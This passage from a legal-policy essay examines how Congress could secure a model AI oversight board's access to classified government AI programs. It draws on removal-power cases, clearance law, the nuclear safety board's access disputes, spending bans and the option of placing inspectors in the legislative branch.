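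The White House can also decide that an empty board is acceptable. A president who doesn't mind the publicity of removing members doesn't need the quieter method of cutting off their access. In July 2026, less than two weeks after *Slaughter*, Trump emptied the leadership of the federal commission that helps set voting-technology standards. The commission's career staff could continue daily operations, according to *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

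Exclusion matters most for overseers whom the president still can't fire. After *Slaughter*, a Congress that wanted an independent AI inspector might put one in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, whose head the president can't remove. Officials outside the executive branch may have a better chance of keeping their posts. The Supreme Court has let Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, who works in the Library of Congress, stay in office while she challenges her removal, but it hasn't decided whether the removal was lawful.

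Placing the inspector in the legislative branch would also weaken the office. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The inspector could therefore examine an AI program and report on it, but Congress could not give the inspector the power to approve or stop a training run. The program would proceed without the inspector's approval, and the agency would lose nothing by excluding the inspector.

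The same is true of an executive board that gave up its approval power hoping to keep its for-cause protection. The overseers best protected against removal are likely to be the ones an agency can most safely exclude.

### Whether total exclusion amounts to removal

If a board keeps its for-cause protection but every member loses access to every classified program, could the members argue that the president has effectively removed them?

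The best argument for treating loss of access as removal is that an office consists of its powers and duties. If Congress lets the president remove an inspector only for neglect or malfeasance, the president shouldn't be able to get the same result by making inspection impossible. Otherwise the law would protect the inspector's title and salary but not the work Congress created the office to do.

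A few courts have accepted similar reasoning. In *State ex rel. Mattson v. Kiedrowski* (1986), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a law that moved most of the state treasurer's responsibilities to another official. The treasurer still had his title, but the court held that the legislature couldn't strip the functions from an office that the state constitution had created. The members could argue by analogy that a president can't strip the functions from an office that Congress has created.

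*Cook* also gives a little support to the argument that taking away an official's functions amounts to removal. To explain why a court could keep Cook in office during her suit, Roberts quoted an old treatise on protecting officials from interference "with the exercise of their functions". Walton's order in the privacy board case restored LeBlanc and Felten to the board and also barred the defendants from depriving them of their ability to do their jobs. But in both cases a president had openly tried to fire the officials, and protecting their functions was part of the remedy. Neither decision holds that the loss of those functions is itself a removal.

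The government could make the simpler argument that a limit on removal restricts only removal. An excluded member still draws her salary, votes and talks to Congress, and she can't be replaced. If Congress had wanted to protect her access, it could have written a separate clause. The government could add that agencies deny people access to particular information every day, and that courts would have no obvious way to decide how many refusals add up to a removal.

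Cases about federal judges mostly support the government. Judge Pauline Newman, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in favor of Thomas Egan, was later in a position much like that of an excluded board member. In September 2023 her colleagues suspended her from hearing cases for refusing to cooperate with an inquiry into her fitness to serve. She kept her office and salary but argued that the suspension was effectively a removal, which for a federal judge requires impeachment. The D.C. Circuit ruled against her in August 2025, largely because a statute and an earlier decision limited what it could review.

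The Supreme Court had avoided a similar question in *Chandler v. Judicial Council of the Tenth Circuit* (1970), after an Oklahoma judge's colleagues took away his cases. These decisions leave the argument open, but the members can't cite any of them as a victory. The comparison is also imperfect, because those judges were disciplining another judge, while the board's members would be losing access to the people they were supposed to inspect by those people's own decision.

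A passage in *Slaughter* could help either side. Early Congresses put the chief justice on boards that oversaw the Mint and the public debt. Roberts wrote that the president could not have fired the chief justice from the Supreme Court but could have ousted him from this work in the executive branch. The government could cite this to argue that losing a function is different from losing an office. The members could reply that Roberts treated ousting the chief justice from a board's work as removing him from that board, even though he would have remained chief justice.

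The argument would be strongest for a board that only inspects classified programs, because its members would have no work left without access. The model board also supervises private companies, and its members could refuse to approve government programs they had not been allowed to inspect, so a court would probably say that they still held working offices. The argument would be even harder to make if the exclusion were only partial.

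Where for-cause protection survives, a board member would benefit from showing that exclusion counts as removal. She could then claim the notice and chance to respond that the Court required in *Cook*, whereas the clearance rules let an agency suspend her access first and explain later, if at all.

If *Slaughter* lets the president fire the model board's members at will, however, persuading a court that their loss of access amounts to removal would only establish that he acted lawfully. The members would do better to argue that they still hold office and that the agency is violating their statutory right to inspect.

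## What Congress can write into law about overseers' access

An excluded board member who argues that an agency is violating her right to inspect needs a statute that grants that right in terms a court can enforce. Congress has written access clauses for several other overseers, but these vary considerably in strength, and nearly all let someone in the executive branch make the final decision on access.

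### Access clauses for other overseers

| Who benefits | What the law promises | Who can override it | Notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Relevant records, and clearances as far as existing procedures allow | Officials who apply the clearance rules | The board reports a refusal to the agency's head | The agency's head must ensure access |
| Kennedy assassination records board | Faster clearances, before confirmation | Officials who apply the clearance rules | None for a lost clearance | None for a lost clearance |
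| Inspectors general at the Pentagon, CIA and ODNI | Access to their agencies' records | The defense secretary, CIA director or director of national intelligence | Reasons go to Congress | Pressure from Congress |
| Members of Congress and federal judges | Exemption from clearance procedures | Whoever decides need-to-know | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | No loss of access in retaliation | The agency, then the director of national intelligence, on appeal | Congress learns the result of the final appeal | Restored position and up to $300,000, but no court review |
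| Congress's defense committees | 30 days' notice of a new Pentagon special access program | The defense secretary can restrict some details to committee leaders | The leaders receive the reasons | Pressure from Congress |

Under *42 USC 2000ee*, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board determines which records it needs. If an agency unreasonably refuses to provide them, its head must ensure that the board gets them. But the right to classified records applies only "consistent with applicable law", and agencies have to provide clearances only as far as existing procedures allow. An official who followed Executive Order 12968 in denying a member's clearance could claim to have complied with both provisions.

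The same law gives the board no access to information about covert actions, the secret operations abroad that a president approves in writing. If Congress copied that exception into the model board's statute, a president could try to deny that board access to the cyber program in the worked example by making the program part of a covert action.

Congress tried to settle clearances early for the Assassination Records Review Board, which decided in the 1990s which records about President Kennedy's murder the public could see. The 1992 law that created the board required nominees to qualify for clearances before a Senate committee considered them. Agencies had to speed up the process but could use their standard procedures. Clearing nominees early made it harder for officials to raise an old concern about a member just before an important vote. The law also let a removed member sue for reinstatement,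 but it gave no similar protection to a sitting member's clearance.

Inspectors general have a stronger right to records, but that right is subject to a more explicit override. By law, agencies cannot withhold a document from the inspector general for the intelligence agencies solely because it is classified or compartmented. But the director of national intelligence can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, and the CIA director can do the same at the CIA. Each must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

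The defense secretary can halt inquiries by the Pentagon's inspector general that require access to sensitive plans or intelligence. The inspector general then has 30 days to report this to Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to give reasons. One advantage of this kind of override over a vague promise of cooperation is that a senior official has to take responsibility for the refusal, whereas a program manager can leave an inspector's name off an access list without explaining it to Congress.

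Members of Congress and federal judges appointed by the president need no clearance. Section 3163 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts them, along with the president and vice president, from the law on clearance procedures. A Justice Department regulation also requires no finding of eligibility for them, though it does require one for magistrate judges, whom other judges appoint. Exempt officials have no clearance that anyone could revoke, but the exemption doesn't put them on any access list. Most of the surveillance court's judges, for example, waited more than four years for access to the NSA program.

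Section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code, which protects whistleblowers, is the closest thing to a general limit on the reasons for taking access away. It forbids agency officials to act against an employee's clearance in retaliation for lawfully reporting lawbreaking, mismanagement or a danger to public safety to a supervisor or inspector general. It covers need-to-know decisions as well as eligibility. It also protects reports employees make as part of their normal duties, which the First Amendment probably doesn't.

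The appeal procedure is much weaker than the prohibition. An employee appeals within her own agency and then to the director of national intelligence. She only has to show that her report contributed to the decision, but the agency wins if it proves it would probably have made the same decision without the report. Whoever decides the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat. She can't appeal a suspension of up to a year for an investigation, and the agency's head can certify that a longer one is needed. The section gives her no right to go to court.

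This procedure would work poorly for the model board's engineers. Their own agency would be the board, which would not be the one that cut off their access, and their final appeal would go to the official who oversees the agency they were inspecting. The prohibition applies to "agency personnel", which probably doesn't include a president who orders the revocation himself.

Other laws are meant to ensure that someone outside the executive branch knows a secret program exists. Under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, the Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees and then wait 30 days before starting one. It must also report each program's costs and milestones every year. The defense secretary can leave information out of those reports for national security reasons, but must give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. That exception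 doesn't cover the 30-day wait. But for nuclear weapons programs, another section of the U.S. Code lets the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, waive the wait too.

Since 2021 the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* has also barred the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs in their jurisdiction. The clause has no national security exception, but it doesn't mention the president and sets no penalty.

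Barriers between military and intelligence special access programs impede even congressional oversight, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The model board would need its own right to be notified of programs, since it can't ask to inspect one it has never heard of.

### The nuclear weapons safety board

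The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) shows how much a stronger access clause can achieve. Congress created this independent five-member board in 1988 to check whether the Energy Department adequately protects people at its nuclear weapons sites, where workers handle plutonium and explosives. The board can inspect, investigate and make recommendations, but the department regulates itself.

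For thirty years the board's statute gave it "ready access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considered necessary. The department dealt with the board under a manual whose first version the two had developed together in 1996. In 2017 the department's laboratory directors complained that the board had become the de facto regulator of all the department's operations. The department then wrote a new order without working with the board. The board's chairman received a draft on April 26, 2018, less than three weeks before the department issued it as Order 140.1.

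Congress had GAO review the order. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) identified these changes from the statute or from long-standing practice:

- The order dropped the words "as the Board considers necessary", which left the department to decide what the board needed.
- It let the department withhold internal drafts, keep the board out of deliberations and refuse some records on privacy grounds.
- It exempted facilities where the department thought an accident could harm only workers on the site.
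- It defined the public as people outside the site boundary, so that workers no longer counted.

The board's technical director, Chris Roscetti, warned that the order could cut the number of facilities open to the board by about 70 percent, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 33*. The board immediately lost some access at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Its staff had long watched experts there deliberate about the safety of the work. Although no one had questioned the staff's clearances, officials stopped admitting them in May 2018 because the meetings were "deliberative".

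The board sent the energy secretary its objections in September. DNFSB's *Board Concerns with DOE Order 140.1* began with the exemptions and cited the department's statutory duty to cooperate. The secretary replied in December that the order didn't hinder the board's work, and that protecting classified and private information was a core responsibility that other laws imposed regardless of the order. That was a sound reason to protect secrets, but it didn't explain why the department should exempt whole facilities or exclude cleared inspectors from safety meetings.

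Congress sided with the board. A defense act that became law on December 20, 2019, changed the board's right of "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department gave a facility. It confirmed that the board could see deliberative material and that its mission included workers' safety. It also required the board and the department to report to Congress twice a year on refused requests. In 2020 the board instructed its staff to keep overseeing all defense nuclear facilities. That June the department issued a new order without the provisions GAO had criticized. It had already agreed to readmit the board's staff to the Pantex meetings as observers on a trial basis.

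The statute had worked, though reversing an order that the department wrote for itself had taken about two years. The secretary may still refuse information to anyone who lacks a clearance or access authorization from the secretary, or who doesn't need the information for their duties, so the head of the department under inspection has a say over who can inspect it. The board interpreted this clause as applying only to individuals, not to the board as a whole. Some of the department's lawyers suggested to GAO that the clause allowed broader refusals than an ordinary need-to-know decision, but they didn't define those broader refusals. GAO recommended a written agreement on what the clause meant, and both agencies agreed to develop one.

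The board then ran short of members. It had only two from January 2025, and Patricia Lee was the only one left after acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended on October 18, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. GAO had warned that a single member could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. In a press release on Summers's departure, DNFSB (2025) reported that he had delegated some powers to senior staff, including requiring reports from the department.

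By the summer of 2026 the board was again complaining about access. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the chair wrote to Congress that the board had been refused unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. An advocacy post, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), adds that the restrictions affected resident inspectors, including those at Los Alamos, which was increasing production of plutonium cores for weapons.

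Few promises could be broader than "prompt and unfettered access". But the 2019 amendments relied on reports to Congress to deal with refusals, and those reports help only if someone in Congress acts on them. The safety board also lacks the model board's power to hold up a program while waiting to see the evidence.

### Whether Congress can compel access

If Congress gave the model board the same promise and a right to sue, the president could still argue that the law was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has never directly decided how far Congress may limit the executive branch's control of classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information*.

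Presidents often argue that the Constitution lets them protect sensitive information in signing statements, the comments they issue when they sign a bill. When George H. W. Bush signed the Kennedy records law, he wrote that the Constitution gave him authority to protect some of the information and that no statute could limit that authority. In 2021 Joe Biden signed the defense act that protects the defense committees' access to classified programs. He wrote that the Constitution let him prevent the disclosure of highly sensitive information and that he would read several of the act's reporting requirements with that in mind. These statements don't change the law, but they show agencies how the president expects them to apply it.

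The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a similar position in 1996, when it advised that Congress could not authorize executive branch employees to give classified information to members of Congress without their superiors' permission. The argument is that the president is responsible for national security and so must be able to control who learns its secrets. This has some force, since it would be absurd for a law to make the president show the model's weights to a board engineer he knew a foreign spy service had recruited.

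Congress has its own constitutional powers to control federal spending, raise armies and make rules for the armed forces. It has also legislated on secrecy for decades. It created the Restricted Data category, ordered the president to establish clearance procedures, let judges review classification under the Freedom of Information Act, and barred agencies from giving clearances to people who use illegal drugs. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court remarked that Congress could establish its own classification procedures, subject to whatever limits executive privilege might impose. But setting procedures is less intrusive than forcing the president to admit a particular person to a program.

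A court would probably start with *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Courts usually follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought the president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized his action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acted against Congress's will. A president who defies a statute can win only if the Constitution gives that power to him alone.

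If an agency excluded the model board in violation of a clear statute, the government would have to show that the president alone controls access. Presidents sometimes win such cases. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the executive branch disregard a law on how passports described Jerusalem, because only the president can recognize foreign governments.

*Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) helps the board more. Congress had taken control of former President Nixon's papers and tapes and ordered government archivists to screen them. The Court upheld the law, partly because the material would stay within the executive branch. The model board could argue that secrets shown to its members would also stay within that branch. *Slaughter* weakens this argument, because the government could reply that the president must be able to control the people who exercise executive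 power.

Congress has the better argument for requiring access when it funds the program and the overseers have passed a background check. Control over access overlaps too much with Congress's powers over spending and military regulation to belong entirely to the president. A law with no exception for an immediate threat would be harder to defend.

The board would also have to persuade a judge to hear the case. *Lee* left room for "congressional action to restrict executive discretion", but the statute would have to give judges a standard they could apply. A right to see the training logs of any model above a stated size within ten days of a written request would be much easier to enforce than a right to "appropriate access", which would lead to the same dispute about security judgments.

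### Access by virtue of office

Congress could make Senate confirmation sufficient for access. The statute would make every confirmed overseer eligible for classified information and provide that her inspection duties establish a need to know for every covered program. Officials would brief her and have her sign the nondisclosure agreement, but they could not deny her access. Judges and members of Congress are already exempt from clearance requirements, but this is only a partial precedent because the Constitution, rather than an ordinary statute, provides for their offices. To reduce the risk of admitting someone disloyal, Congress could require a full background investigation before confirmation, as it did for the Kennedy board.

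This provision would achieve little if it covered the five members but not the engineers they rely on. Congress has a similar problem, because its members need no clearances but their staff do. The Congressional Research Service (2011) lists staff clearances among Congress's safeguards for classified information.

Congress would find it harder to justify automatic eligibility for thirty board employees whom the Senate never examined. It could instead let the board clear its own staff under the ordinary guidelines and require other agencies to accept the results. Agencies already have to accept each other's clearances, but the U.S. Code allows national security exceptions in individual cases, and an agency under inspection would have a strong incentive to ask for one.

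In its August report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence favored faster clearance decisions or one-time read-ins for leading AI companies and researchers, so that they could help counter foreign threats. Overseers could be given access in the same ways, though agencies are usually more willing to share secrets with people who are helping them.

An agency could also deny that a program was covered. It might divide one training run among several contractors, or describe a new model as an update to an old one. A definition based on total computing power would make this harder, especially if agencies had to notify the board 30 days before starting. The notice requirement would still depend on officials reporting programs they wanted to hide.

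### Revocation only for stated causes

Congress would need a way to revoke automatic access, because a member might start leaking. It could limit the grounds to a few serious causes, such as disclosing secrets or concealing payments from a foreign government, so that an incomplete travel form would no longer be enough. A judge could examine the evidence in private.

Senators Mark Warner and Susan Collins have proposed a broader but weaker protection. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner & Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Transparent Standards* (2025) describes their bill, first introduced in 2019, which would base clearance decisions on published criteria and forbid revocations for political retaliation. It would also guarantee employees an appeal, but the text from the Office of Sen. Susan Collins has each agency establish its own process, "consistent with the interest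 of national security". Representative Dave Min and colleagues introduced a related bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4237* (2025), on the process for denying or ending access.

The model board would need a reviewer outside the executive branch. *Egan* leaves room for this, because the Supreme Court expected deference unless Congress had "specifically" provided otherwise. Judges already read secret evidence in surveillance cases and some criminal trials. But if Congress told them to give agencies "the utmost deference", their review might not change many decisions.

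An agency could get around the provision by suspending a member and taking months to bring charges. To prevent this, the statute could allow an immediate suspension but end it after ten days unless a judge extended it. The risk is that a judge might let a leaker regain access before investigators had enough evidence. The agency could also leave a member's clearance in place but block her access by denying that she has a need to know, so the provision would have to cover both clearance and need-to-know decisions, as the whistleblower law does.

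The president's power to fire members is a more serious problem, because the government could argue that *Slaughter* also bars Congress from requiring cause to end their access. The provision would be more useful for the board's career staff, because a president would have more trouble dismissing them one by one without attracting attention.

### A ban on spending

Congress could forbid spending on any covered AI program unless the board certified that it had received the access it was due. The president could still keep a program secret from the board, but Congress wouldn't pay for it. Congress already forbids spending on covert actions that the president hasn't approved in writing. It also uses spending bans for smaller matters. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2026 bill, for example, would bar using intelligence money to move a Homeland Security intelligence office to a building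 the department doesn't own.

A spending ban puts pressure on people who have little stake in winning a dispute with the board. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who knowingly violate such a ban can be fined or imprisoned. The Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under the Act, but a budget officer might still refuse to approve the payments.

In the late 1980s the courts nearly decided whether Congress may use its spending power this way. Congress had banned spending on certain nondisclosure agreements for people with clearances, partly to protect their communication with Congress. A federal judge in Washington struck down the ban in 1988, relying on *Egan*. In *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989), the Supreme Court vacated the ruling and told the judge not to decide a constitutional conflict between the branches unless necessary. The 1988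 ruling is no longer a precedent, but the government could make the same argument again.

The executive branch argues that Congress can't use spending bans to take away the president's constitutional powers, and it has acted on that view. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral activities with China. The office held meetings with Chinese officials anyway, and the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to diplomacy. GAO found that the office had violated the Antideficiency Act by spending about $3,500. The argument would be weaker for an AI program, because Congress is free to refuse to fund one at all.

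An agency could get around a spending ban by paying from another account, or by letting a contractor train the model with the contractor's own money and then buying the finished product. Congress often puts spending bans in annual laws, which expire unless it renews them. A permanent statute that covered purchases as well as training would close some of these gaps.

The wording also matters if the board loses its quorum. As with approval of training runs, the loss would stall the program only if the law required the board's certificate before the program could spend money. Congress might find such a stall hard to accept for a program it believed was racing China, and could add a presidential waiver. A president willing to exclude the board would probably be willing to sign the waiver too.

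### Overseers in the legislative branch

Congress could also place the inspectors in the legislative branch, where the president couldn't fire them, though they would have to give up the power to approve training runs. Their access would be less protected than their jobs, because the executive branch would still investigate and clear them and control the program's access list.

GAO has a similar problem. Federal law gives it a right to agency records and lets its head sue for them, but not when the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president could probably use that exception for the cyber program in the worked example. In 2002 a judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because GAO's head lacked standing. In 2017 Congress affirmed GAO's right to sue, but a statute can't remove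 every constitutional objection to such a case.

Moving the inspectors to Congress would also strengthen the president's constitutional argument, because the secrets would leave the executive branch. The inspectors would, however, have closer ties to committees that can subpoena officials, hold up nominations and cut a program's budget. Congress could expand the 2021 protection for the defense committees' access so that it also covers inspectors working for them. But a committee would have to be willing to fight for its inspectors, and one controlled by the president's party might not be.
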